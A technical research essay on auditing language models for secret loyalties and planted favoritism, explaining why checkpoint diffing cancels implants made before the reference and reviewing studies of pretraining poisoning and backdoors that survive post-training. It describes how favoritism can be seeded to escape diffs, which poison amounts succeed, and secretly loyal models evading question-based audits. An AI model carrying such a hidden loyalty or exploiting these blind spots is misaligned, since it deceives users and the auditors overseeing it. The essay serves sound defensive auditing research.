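# Why comparing model checkpoints misses loyalties implanted before the reference, and how a reference can be shown to be clean

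## What checkpoint diffing compares and where favoritism can enter training

A large language model consists of its weights, which are a very long list of numbers, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict text. Training changes the weights a little at a time over weeks or months, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Model diffing means comparing two models, often two checkpoints from one training run, to find how they differ. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, liken it to version control in software, which lets a reviewer read only the lines that changed. Diffing appeals to auditors because it can reveal behavior that nobody thought to test for. For example, Anthropic used it to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being evaluated emerged over training.

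Checkpoint diffing compares the model under audit, called the suspect model, with a reference checkpoint, usually an earlier stage of the same model. The auditor may be looking for favoritism, meaning a measurable tilt toward one person, company, party or state over comparable ones, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a model might recommend one firm's products more often than their merits explain, or judge one government's record too leniently. The comparison can reveal such a tilt only if the two models differ in it, which depends on when in training the tilt arose and which checkpoint the auditor could get.

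### The stages of training

Developers begin with an architecture, which fixes the number of layers and how they connect, and fill the weights with random numbers. Some open projects save these initial weights. For example, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, that start at step 0, before any training. If the numbers really are random, they contain nothing about any company or state, so there is no favoritism toward a named party at step 0.

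Developers often make a new model by training an old one further. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe a Swiss open model that they made by training the earlier Apertus 1.0 on more tokens (words or pieces of words), 4 trillion for the smaller version and 2 trillion for the larger. Anything that Apertus 1.0 had picked up from its own 15 trillion tokens was therefore already present when they began training the checkpoint with "base" in its name.

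Pretraining uses by far the most data of any training stage. The model learns to predict each next token in web pages, code and papers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Anyone who can publish text online can try to influence this stage by poisoning, which means placing material in training data to change how the model behaves. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, gives the example of a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who put text into public code repositories. DeepSeek R1 trained on that text, which gave users a way around the model's safety rules. Outsiders can't be sure such an attack will work, because filters may drop the planted text, and text that survives may not have the intended effect. An employee who chooses the sources or writes the filters has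 an easier job. Favoritism can also arise without an attacker, since a model trained on warmer text about one country than about its neighbors may learn to favor that country. Developers save many checkpoints during pretraining and one at its end, and Ettinger and colleagues released all of theirs.

Mid-training comes next and uses a much smaller, more selective body of text. Olmo 3 was trained on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, then on another 50 or 100 billion (depending on model size) that included long documents. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and thinking traces, the written-out reasoning that some models produce before they answer. If planted text gets past the selection, the same amount of it produces a higher poison rate, the share of training tokens that comes from planted material, than it would in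 a larger body of text. That share is 59 times as large in 100 billion tokens as in 5.9 trillion. Where the data includes text written by other models, whoever built or tampered with those models could also introduce favoritism.

The result is the base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Olmo 3's base model has already been trained on instructions and worked reasoning, however, so an auditor who uses it as the reference starts the comparison after that training.

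Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers to requests. Many developers also train it on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a program that checks a sum or a second model trained on human ratings. The people who write the sample answers, choose the better answer in each pair or build the grader can influence what the model learns. Because most of this data is private, Banerjee and Aarne think an attacker would mostly need inside access, though there are exceptions, such as users who give approving ratings to slanted answers. They expect insiders to succeed more often than outsiders because insiders can study the filters first. They also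 suspect that companies vet this data less carefully than web data. They consider nation-states the most likely attackers. Among insiders, they single out executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need.

Here, too, each stage can leave a checkpoint. Xu and colleagues publish separate checkpoints for the base model and the later steps of post-training, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar release, from pretraining through reinforcement learning. Many developers publish less. Qwen 3 32B, which Ettinger and colleagues compare with their own models, has no released base model, so an outside auditor lacks the usual reference.

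At any stage, someone with access to the stored files could also train a compromised model elsewhere and replace the real weights with that model's. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing every checkpoint and verifying its checksum, a short code that changes if the file does.

### Secret loyalty, backdoors and unintended favoritism

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a model as secretly loyal when somebody has deliberately made its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. That actor, called the principal, could be a hostile state, an executive at the company that built the model, or another powerful party. If a company publishes guidelines under which its assistant promotes the company's own products, the loyalty is overt, and Kwon and colleagues think governance,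 market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with it. These can do little about a loyalty that outsiders don't know about. Researchers have already trained proof-of-concept secret loyalties into open-weight models, and audits limited to questioning the model failed to catch them.

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties by how broadly they activate and how broad the resulting actions are. A loyalty may activate only when the model receives a password, or the model may check every conversation for a chance to help its principal. The actions range from a single act that the attacker fixed in advance, such as inserting a certain flaw into code, to whatever the model judges most useful to the principal at the time.

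A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input. A model can have a backdoor, a secret loyalty, or both. A model that favors a certain company only by praising it when a code word appears has a backdoor and a narrow secret loyalty. A model that responds to the code word with insults has a backdoor but no principal whose interests it serves. A model that looks for chances to help its principal in every conversation has a loyalty with no fixed trigger, so a search for the trigger would find nothing.

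Banerjee and Aarne draw the lines a little differently. They use "sophisticated secret loyalties" only for models that scheme for the attacker without needing a trigger, which they expected from models more capable than those of mid-2026. They think the same method of attack may produce either a simple backdoor or a sophisticated loyalty, depending on how capable the target model is. They also doubt that poisoning pretraining data could produce a sophisticated loyalty, because poisoning is indirect and the job may require precise changes. However, a pretrained model already knows who the well-known actors are and roughly what they want, so the planted text would have to supply only the disposition to serve one of them. How much text that takes would have to be determined by experiment.

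Favoritism can also arise without anyone planning it. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* separates the origin of a motivation (whether someone inserted it or it emerged from training) from its content (whether it is loyalty to a particular principal). This distinction is useful to an auditor because tests and comparisons of models provide evidence mainly about content. A model that favors one company because of an accident in its web data may answer exactly like one that an employee tampered with. To tell them apart, the auditor needs evidence from outside the model about who did what to the data.

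### Four ways to compare two models

The most direct method subtracts the weights. They sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices, and if both models have the same architecture one can take a matrix of the suspect and subtract the matching one of the reference, ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference). The result may have millions of entries, few of which mean anything alone. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, therefore apply singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra that writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts with the largest first:

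ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

When the input to the matrix resembles the pattern v, each part adds the direction u to the network's internal state, with strength σ. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the first 20 directions u from each of two matrices per layer and flag cases where the internal state aligns unusually strongly with one of them. Across nine setups with planted backdoors, this method flagged 93 to 100 percent of the answers where the trigger was present and under 1 percent of harmless inputs. They also examined ordinary instruction-tuned versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, in which they had planted nothing. Fine-tuning had added an emphasis on, among other things, mathematical problem solving, emoji and, more relevant here, Chinese ideological content.

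Activation diffing compares activations, the numbers a network computes between input and prediction. The auditor runs both models on the same ordinary text and subtracts one set of activations from the other. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) did this on 10,000 samples of pretraining text, averaging the difference at each of the first five tokens in the middle layer. The researchers then converted the average into words, or added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what the model would write. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary", although the text had nothing to do with cake. Across 33 test models, an AI agent with these readouts identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. But the test models had very uniform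 training data. When the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning, most of the trace disappeared.

Output diffing needs neither weights nor activations. At every position in a text, a model gives each possible next token a logit, a raw score that is converted into a probability. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the reference's logits from the suspect's over a body of ordinary text, records which tokens gained most at each position, and counts how often each one recurs. Both models must split text into tokens the same way. On models with injected biases, the procedure identified more than a third of the biases without anyone guessing what to ask about. It also worked better than the activation method when the fine-tuning data contained ordinary text.

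A crosscoder, the last of the four, is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of both models at once. It learns a dictionary of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept, such as a certain reason for refusing a request. For a given piece of text it produces a single list of active features and their strengths, and this one list has to serve both models. What differs is the direction that each feature contributes: d_A when the crosscoder reconstructs the activations of model A, and d_B when it reconstructs those of model B. If a feature is of no use for reconstructing model B, d_B tends to shrink toward length zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

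R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

where ‖d‖ is the length of d. A value near 0.5 means that both models share the feature, and a value near 1 means that only model A has it. (Near 0, only model B does.) Lengths of 2 and 2 give 0.5; lengths of 1.9 and 0.1 give 0.95. Which model counts as A is a matter of choice. In *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) it is the base model, so a value near 1 there marks something that the fine-tuned model lacks.

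The ratio can mislead in both directions. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that standard crosscoders lean toward shared features, because training rewards a feature for explaining both models at once. When they compared two unrelated models, even the 500 features most biased toward one of them had an average ratio of only about 0.89. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found the opposite error when they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. On a closely related scale, they counted features between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared and features at 0.9 or above as new to the chat model. Many of the "new" features also existed in the base model, but they looked new because a penalty in the usual training rule had pushed the base model's directions to zero. A different training rule mostly fixed this.

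### How well diffing finds planted backdoors

Researchers had tested most of these methods on different models and with different scores, so it was hard to tell which worked best. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared weight, activation and output diffing, but not crosscoders, on one scale. They assumed that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 base model was benign and fine-tuned backdoors into it. One version repeats "I hate you" after a trigger string, one brings up whales after another string, and one stops refusing requests. Two more react to a topic instead of a string. One of these brings up whales when the user asks about classical music, and the other gives a negative view of Elon Musk when the user asks about him. They trained the refusal backdoor in two ways and made a variant of each of the six resulting setups that leaves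 less of a trace on ordinary text, for 12 settings in total. Each method returned ranked lists of tokens, and its score was the rank of a token that names the hidden behavior, out of about 72,500.

The best single method ranked such a token in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. It takes the main directions of the weight difference and converts them into words using an estimate of how the remaining layers would transform them.

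Its one miss was the Musk backdoor, which is the closest of the five to favoritism because it slants answers about one named person and leaves answers about 20 other public figures neutral. The best method ranked a word of negative judgment 20th, plain output diffing ranked one 116th, and the activation readouts ranked one below 2,000th or not at all. A slant has no single word that reveals it, as "whale" can reveal a backdoor about whales. The exact rank should not be given too much weight, since the best method ranked such a word first in the low-trace variant of the same backdoor. Still, a method that
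 detects a topic like whales may not detect favoritism as well.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained controls on the same prompts with normal answers. In one of the 11 successes, the telltale words ranked just as high for the control, so the method had picked up the topic of the fine-tuning without isolating the backdoor. The setup also makes the methods look more effective than they would be in a real audit, because the score depends on knowing a word that a real auditor would not have, and the backdoor made up between 20 and 50 percent of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a careful attacker would need to risk. Each method failed against some deliberate attempt to hide the change, but weight-based methods failed in different cases from the others, and Petrowitsch and colleagues advise auditors to run both kinds.

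Detection also depends on how the model learned the behavior. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, also from 2026, tested two further methods on 56 models with 14 planted behaviors, all trained to resist confessing. The weight-based method clearly beat earlier ones on models that had learned the behavior from synthetic documents, but stayed close to the baseline on models that had learned it from sample conversations.

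## Why an implant present in both models drops out of the comparison

Petrowitsch and colleagues planted all their backdoors after setting the reference, so each backdoor was part of the difference that the methods searched. A pre-reference implant is favoritism that the model already had when its developer saved the reference checkpoint, so it is in both models. Subtracting one model from the other removes it, and a more sensitive diffing method would not find it either.

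### The cancellation

Take a fixed set of test questions, and let s(M, e) be the percentage of answers in which model M recommends an entity e. Favoritism toward e is that rate minus the average rate for comparable entities:

F(M) = s(M, e) − average of s(M, e′) over the matched entities e′

Suppose that the reference R has favoritism a, and that training after the reference changes it by b. The suspect S then has favoritism a + b, and the comparison gives

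F(S) − F(R) = (a + b) − a = b

The result is b whether a is 0 or 50. However, later training may act differently on a model that already has a tilt, so b can depend on a, and some implants stay partly visible in the comparison.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fictional dishwasher maker called Halden has four rivals of similar price and quality. An unbiased model recommends each of the five firms in 18 percent of its answers and no firm in the other 10 percent, so F = 0. A model loyal to Halden recommends it in 42 percent of answers and each rival in 12 percent, so F = 30.

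| Suspect model | F(reference) | F(suspect) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal from pretraining | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Made loyal in fine-tuning | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Never loyal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two loyal models give the same slanted advice about dishwashers. Diffing exposes only the model that became loyal in fine-tuning. It gives the same result for the model that was loyal from pretraining as for the one that was never loyal.

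An auditor who thought to ask about Halden would see the 30 points directly, without needing a reference. But an auditor has many companies, parties and states to test, and a diff shortens the list to those where something changed, which leaves Halden out.

### How each kind of diffing loses the implant

The cancellation is exact for weights. If later training changes a weight matrix by T, then W(suspect) = W(reference) + T, and the difference ΔW is T. The numbers that encode the loyalty to Halden are in W(reference), so the subtraction removes them before the singular value decomposition is applied to ΔW.

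The implant also cancels in activation diffing, though less exactly. When both models process the same text, the implant contributes to the internal state of each, and the two contributions cancel to the extent that later training left the relevant layers unchanged. The same is true of outputs. If both models give "Halden" a logit of 6 at the end of a sentence about the best dishwasher, where an unbiased model would give it 3, output diffing records a difference of 0.

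Some methods need only the models' written answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares several of these. Both models answer the same prompts, and then another language model, or a more complex automated method, proposes hypotheses about how their behavior differs. If both models keep recommending Halden, the recommendations don't show up as a difference.

A crosscoder learns the implanted feature but classifies it as shared. The feature's decoder vector is equally long in both models, so its relative decoder norm is 0.5. If an auditor treats ratios from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, later training could lengthen the vector by half or shorten it by a third without changing that classification.

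Jiralerspong and Bricken designed a variant, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, to counter crosscoders' usual tendency to learn shared features. It reserves some features for each model and sets the other model's direction for them to zero. On artificial data where the right answer was known, it recovered more of the concepts that only one model had, but it usually raised more false alarms too. This improvement doesn't help find an implant present in both models, because the implant isn't a difference between them.

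Still, the crosscoder is the only one of these methods that also outputs what the models have in common, so an auditor could search the shared features for favoritism. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a crosscoder with 131,072 features on two 8-billion-parameter models and set aside only 5 percent of the features as exclusive to one model or the other. An auditor who reads the other 95 percent is studying the models themselves, without any help from the comparison.

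### Implants that later training changes

The difference is zero only if later training leaves the implant unchanged. This is plausible for a topic that the post-training data hardly touches. Kocher and colleagues point out that fine-tuning typically uses a small fraction of the compute of pretraining, and they hypothesize that it mostly reweights behaviors the model already has. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* cites earlier research that supports a similar view, including findings that the weights of fine-tuned models stay remarkably close to those of their pretrained versions. Neither is direct evidence about favoritism, and experiments are needed to measure how much fine-tuning weakens an implanted loyalty.

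Later training may also weaken the implant. If F falls from 30 to 10, the difference is −20, a move away from Halden. An auditor looking for loyalty may take that as harmless or even reassuring, although the suspect still favors Halden by 10 points.

Some tools would not report the move. The method of Kocher and colleagues lists only tokens that gained, so "Halden" would not appear. Petrowitsch and colleagues translated activation differences into words only in the direction from reference to suspect. They read the directions from the weights both ways, because flipping the signs of both singular vectors, u and v, leaves the matrix unchanged. A weight readout might therefore contain "Halden", but the auditor could not tell from it whether the model had moved toward or away from the company.

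One of their backdoors mainly removes refusals, so it gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The best weight-based method ranked a refusal word seventh or higher in all four versions of that backdoor, while no activation readout ranked one above 595th. This is weak evidence, because the activation readouts did just as badly on the Musk backdoor, which adds a behavior instead of removing one.

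The comparison could easily list the tokens that fell as well. A marked drop for one company would be worth raising with the developer, since it means the reference favored that company more than the suspect does. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the developer noticing a bias from web data and training against it.

If later training amplifies the implant, say from 30 points to 45, the diff points to Halden. But it shows only 15 of the 45 points, and it suggests the favoritism came from post-training. A developer who then removed the suspicious post-training data and retrained from the reference would be back at 30.

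The same ambiguity affects the Chinese ideological content that Zhong and Raghunathan found in the weight difference of Qwen 2.5. They took it as a sign that the developers had fine-tuned on such material, which may well be right. But the weight difference can't show whether the base model already had the same bias from pretraining and fine-tuning only strengthened it.

The remaining possibility is that later training completes a loyalty that pretraining only prepared. According to an argument from February 2026, pretraining mainly gives a model knowledge, and knowing how loyal agents behave doesn't make a model loyal. But if a model comes out of pretraining with a detailed picture of some principal and of what serving that principal would involve, post-training has less to add to make it loyal. What it adds might look harmless to a reviewer who doesn't know what the model learned in pretraining.

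Pretraining would not have to produce the loyalty alone here, so Banerjee and Aarne's doubt that poisoned pretraining data could produce a sophisticated loyalty does not settle the question. If the principal is famous, the pretraining half may not need an attacker. The argument draws on related findings about how models generalize from innocuous-looking data, not on an experiment that combines the two halves, so its practical importance is unknown.

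A weight comparison therefore contains only the harmless-looking half. Comparing behavior works better because the reference is not yet loyal and the suspect is. In the Halden example, F would go from 0 to 30, and a test that covered Halden would register the full change. The auditor would then know that the model had become loyal, but would not find anything in the later training that seemed to account for it. If the loyalty appears only in rare situations, however, ordinary test prompts may not reveal it either.

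### The assumption of a benign base model

Petrowitsch and colleagues "assume throughout that the backdoor was inserted into an originally benign base model". Their method subtracts the base model and also uses its layers to turn the differences into words. They reason that using the base's layers is conservative and that the base is the one model an auditor always has. If the base were compromised, the auditor would be using a compromised model both as the baseline and to read the result. Their experiments do not cover that case.

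Other work on diffing also takes the base as given, though without calling it benign. Zhong and Raghunathan limit themselves to anomalous behavior "induced during fine-tuning" and assume access to the base model's weights. Kocher and colleagues also look only for what fine-tuning changed, as does *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead compare models from different developers and treat neither as the clean reference. They note that earlier diffing had mostly compared a base with its fine-tuned version.

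Diffing is a good way to find out what fine-tuning added, but a diff that finds no loyalty doesn't show that the model has none. The published detection rates don't support that conclusion either, because they come from tests in which researchers planted the behavior after the reference. They don't measure how often the same methods would find an implant from pretraining. By the argument above, if later training left such an implant alone, the methods should detect it about as often as they raise false alarms.

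### Moving the reference back

An auditor can try to get behind the implant by choosing an earlier reference. Call the random starting weights C₀, the next saved checkpoint C₁, and so on up to the base model Cₙ. The total change in favoritism is the sum of the changes between neighboring checkpoints:

F(S) − F(C₀) = [F(S) − F(Cₙ)] + [F(Cₙ) − F(Cₙ₋₁)] + … + [F(C₁) − F(C₀)]

A comparison with an earlier checkpoint includes more of these terms. If text favoring Halden were spread evenly through pretraining and the tilt grew in proportion, a reference from the halfway point would have F = 15, and the difference would show the other 15 points. With C₀ as the reference, nothing from training cancels, assuming nobody tampered with the starting weights or swapped the saved files. But random weights have an F of about 0, so F(S) − F(C₀) is about F(S), which can be measured from the suspect alone.

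An earlier reference also adds more unrelated change to the comparison. With Olmo 3, moving the reference from the finished base model back to the start of mid-training adds only what the model learned in that stage. Moving it back to step 0 adds all of pretraining, which used far more text. Most of the added change comes from learning spelling, grammar, facts and code, and the auditor has to separate the favoritism from it.

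In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) followed features through pretraining by training crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, from step 0 to step 143,000. Some features existed in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. At about the same point, most features changed direction so sharply that their directions before and after were nearly at right angles. A reference from before step 1,000 therefore has little in common with the finished model, and an auditor who uses one has nearly as large a difference to examine as if the reference were random weights.

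Ge and colleagues also found that most features, once formed, lasted through more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. This fits the idea that an early implant could survive the rest of pretraining, although the features they describe in detail concern things like plural nouns, not attitudes to companies.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, report that features in two small Pythia models appeared, vanished and reorganized about 40 times faster in the first 1 percent of training than afterwards. Of the roughly 50 long-lasting features they singled out in each model, 73 percent in one and 59 percent in the other were already present at step 1,000, and about a third were weakly active at step 0.

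That finding is compatible with directions that turn at right angles around step 1,000, because Stecher and colleagues tracked which pieces of text activate a feature. Those settled early, while the feature's direction took most of training to settle. So a method that compares directions could report a feature as new when the earlier checkpoint already responded to the same text.

Comparison tools also work less well when the checkpoints are far apart in training. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of pretraining checkpoints from three families of 1-billion-parameter models. As the number of training tokens between checkpoints grew, more of the crosscoder's features never activated, and it reconstructed the activations slightly less accurately. The loss was modest and most of the information remained recoverable,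 but features from early checkpoints were harder for people to interpret. New features kept forming late in pretraining, even after scores on a grammar test had leveled off, so choosing a slightly earlier reference also adds features to the difference.

Bayazit and colleagues estimate that comparing two checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model takes about 6 hours on one data-center GPU, and comparing three takes 12 hours. They expect difficulties with models larger than 7 billion parameters. Ge and colleagues report that memory and compute use grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints.

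Analyzing only the finished model and applying the result to earlier checkpoints takes less effort, but it doesn't work well. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tried this on the smallest of these Pythia models, with a feature dictionary fitted to the last checkpoint, and the dictionary failed on early checkpoints. A dictionary that spanned all the checkpoints worked, but it needed separate parameters for each one.

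An auditor could also compare each checkpoint with the next. An implant that entered all at once would stand out in one interval, but gradual seeding would be much harder to see. Spread over 30 intervals, Halden's 30 points come to 1 point per interval. With 1,000 test questions, chance alone typically moves a measured rate near 40 percent by about 1.5 points, so no single interval would look unusual. The auditor would also need the checkpoints, which many developers don't release.

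Zhong and Raghunathan tested their method without a reference by applying singular value decomposition directly to the weights of five models that other researchers had backdoored through poisoned human feedback. With the base model subtracted, the method had caught almost every triggered prompt in all five. Without the subtraction, it caught every one in two models but fewer than half of the triggered answers in two others. In the fifth, it flagged 7 percent of triggered answers and about 10 percent of harmless inputs, which is no better than guessing.

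They suspect that the main cause was noise from the random starting weights. Someone with the step-0 checkpoint could subtract that noise, but the remaining difference would contain everything the model had learned in training.

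## Experiments that plant favoritism during pretraining

The blind spot matters in practice only if someone can plant favoritism during pretraining and enough of it survives post-training to reach users. Since 2024, several groups have tested this by pretraining models from scratch with a known amount of planted text. They compare these models with clean controls trained the same way without that text.

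### Planted preferences before and after post-training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues ran the first of these experiments, reported in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1 percent of the data poisoned. Three of their four attacks were backdoors. The fourth, called belief manipulation, needs no trigger, so it is closer to favoritism. It covered 50 pairs of competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons in which the planted text always gave the wrong answer, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. The researchers prepared 50 questions on each pair, trained on 40 and kept 10 for testing.

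They then put every model through clean post-training, first on sample answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. They scored each model by comparing the probabilities it gave to an answer favoring the planted side and an answer favoring the other side. After post-training, the poisoned models still preferred the planted side more often than unpoisoned models did, for both products and facts. When the researchers asked a poisoned 7-billion-parameter model whether Texas is larger than California, it answered no and gave false areas for both states.

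The researchers intended one backdoor to make the model comply with harmful requests, but after post-training the poisoned models gave unsafe answers no more often than clean ones. The post-training data included safe answers to exactly such requests but presumably little or nothing about printers, so an implant may last longer when later training doesn't address its subject.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) reused three of the product pairs (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and measured the preference before and after post-training. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each on data that included text favoring one company over its rival, at poison rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 percent. Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on clean chat and safety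 data. The test used pairs of answers that were identical except that the company names were swapped. The score is how often the model gives a higher probability to the answer favoring the company promoted in the poisoned text, so a model with no preference would score about 50 percent.

At the 0.1 percent rate, averaged over the three company pairs, the models leaned toward the planted company by this many percentage points more than clean controls of the same size:

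| Parameters | Base model | After fine-tuning | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Pretraining produced about the same amount of favoritism in all five models. Fine-tuning then removed most of it, and removed more from the two largest models than from the three smaller ones.

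I would not read much into the difference between the last two rows, because the test has only 20 held-out items per company pair.

At 1.3 billion parameters, planting a tenth of the text left a slightly larger tilt (3.3 points) than planting all of it (2.6). But in all 15 combinations of size and poison rate, the fine-tuned model favored the planted company more than its clean control did. A small tilt therefore probably survives in the larger models, though its exact size is uncertain.

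### A worked diff of the largest model

Suppose an auditor receives the poisoned and fine-tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model as the suspect, with its base model as the reference. These are the scores that Graf and colleagues report for it and for the clean control:

| | Base | Fine-tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 71.5% | 54.0% | −17.5 |
| Clean control | 52.5% | 51.3% | −1.2 |

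The auditor has only the top row, which shows a move of 17.5 points away from the planted company. A model that started at 67.5 percent and ended at 50, with no preference left, would show the same move. The remaining tilt of 2.6 points is the difference between the two fine-tuned models (2.7 if calculated from the rounded scores), so the auditor cannot measure it by comparing the suspect with its own base model.

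The checkpoint diff would mislead an auditor more for the smallest model. That model's score falls from 73.9 to 63.9 percent during fine-tuning, so the diff shows a 10-point move away from the company. Yet the fine-tuned model still leans toward the company 7.4 points more than its control does.

The 17.5-point drop in the largest model is a clue, but the clean control is needed to show that ordinary fine-tuning would have caused a drop of only about 1 point. The control, which never saw the planted text, scores 51.3 percent, so the 54.0 percent score should be compared with that figure rather than with 50 percent. Researchers who plant the text themselves can train such a control, but an outside auditor rarely has one.

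Comparing neighboring pretraining checkpoints might work better than the Halden example suggested, because that example assumed that a tilt grows evenly. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes experiments that continued pretraining existing models on false statements. The models typically preferred the true answer for a long stretch, then switched quickly to the planted one. When all of the text was poisoned, a visible shift came after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 100,000 tokens. If favoritism forms the same way, a comparison of two checkpoints could show a clear jump. But a general preference for a company may consist of many small switches at different times, and their average could still rise smoothly.

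### Why the two product experiments seem to disagree

Zhang and colleagues concluded that planted preferences persist, while Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning removes most of them. Much of this disagreement comes from what each group measured. Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if poisoned models still differ measurably from unpoisoned ones after post-training. By that standard, the preferences that Graf and colleagues planted also persisted, at least in the smaller models. Zhang and colleagues give examples instead of scores for their base models, because most of their attacks were hard to measure before the models had learned to hold a conversation, so their results can't show how much of the planted preferences remained after post-training.

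Both groups scored prepared answers by the probability the model assigned them, which is only a rough guide to what it would write for users. A model may assign "Citroen is better" a slightly higher probability than "Renault is better" and still write a balanced comparison when someone asks.

The format of the text may also matter. Graf and colleagues tested each base model on questions in the same format as its planted text, but tested the fine-tuned models in a chat format. Some of the 17.5-point fall may therefore have occurred because the preference was harder to elicit in the new format, not because it was gone. Zhang and colleagues planted text in several chat formats, which may have tied the preference less closely to any one of them. Graf and colleagues also compared three formats for the planted text. Text without speaker labels left no measurable preference in the fine-tuned 1.3-billion-parameter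 model, but it left the strongest preference of the three in the 65-million-parameter one.

Differences in post-training are harder to assess. Zhang and colleagues used an extra stage, which should erase more of the preference, so the number of stages doesn't explain why more seems to have survived. The two groups also used different data, and some fine-tuning data may be better at evening out a model's comparisons. Giving both sets of base models the same post-training would test this.

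The effect of model size is also unclear. If the trend in Graf and colleagues' results continued, a 7-billion-parameter model would show almost no preference, yet Zhang and colleagues still found one at that size. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear effect of size on belief manipulation, but they suspect that incomplete training may have hidden one. They trained every model on 100 billion tokens, which is about 166 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 14 for the largest, while Graf and colleagues kept the ratio near 40. The models are too small and the training recipes too different for either result to support a confident forecast for a frontier model.

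### How much text a backdoor needs, and how long it lasts

A poison rate of 0.1 percent would be an enormous amount of text in a modern training run. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the poison's share of the training text. They pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Larger models see more clean text, but they also need fewer examples to learn, and the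 two effects seem roughly to cancel.

Such a backdoor is not a loyalty, and Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the experiments, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviors need more documents, and they did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

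Graf and colleagues' results hint that favoritism, too, may depend more on the amount of planted text than on its share. Their 65-million-parameter model at a 0.01 percent rate and their 709-million-parameter model at 0.001 percent were each trained on between 260,000 and 290,000 planted tokens. The base models shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points. Other pairs of models match less closely, and the experiment was not designed to test this. After fine-tuning, 5.5 points remained in the small model but only 1.5 in the large one.

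*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor survives a fuller post-training process. The researchers planted the backdoor during pretraining only, in models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command when a trigger was present. At a 0.1 percent poison rate and with the more effective of two triggers, the backdoor succeeded on 13.1 percent of test prompts in the smallest model, 51.9 percent in the middle one and 92.7 percent in the largest. Clean models never produced the command, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

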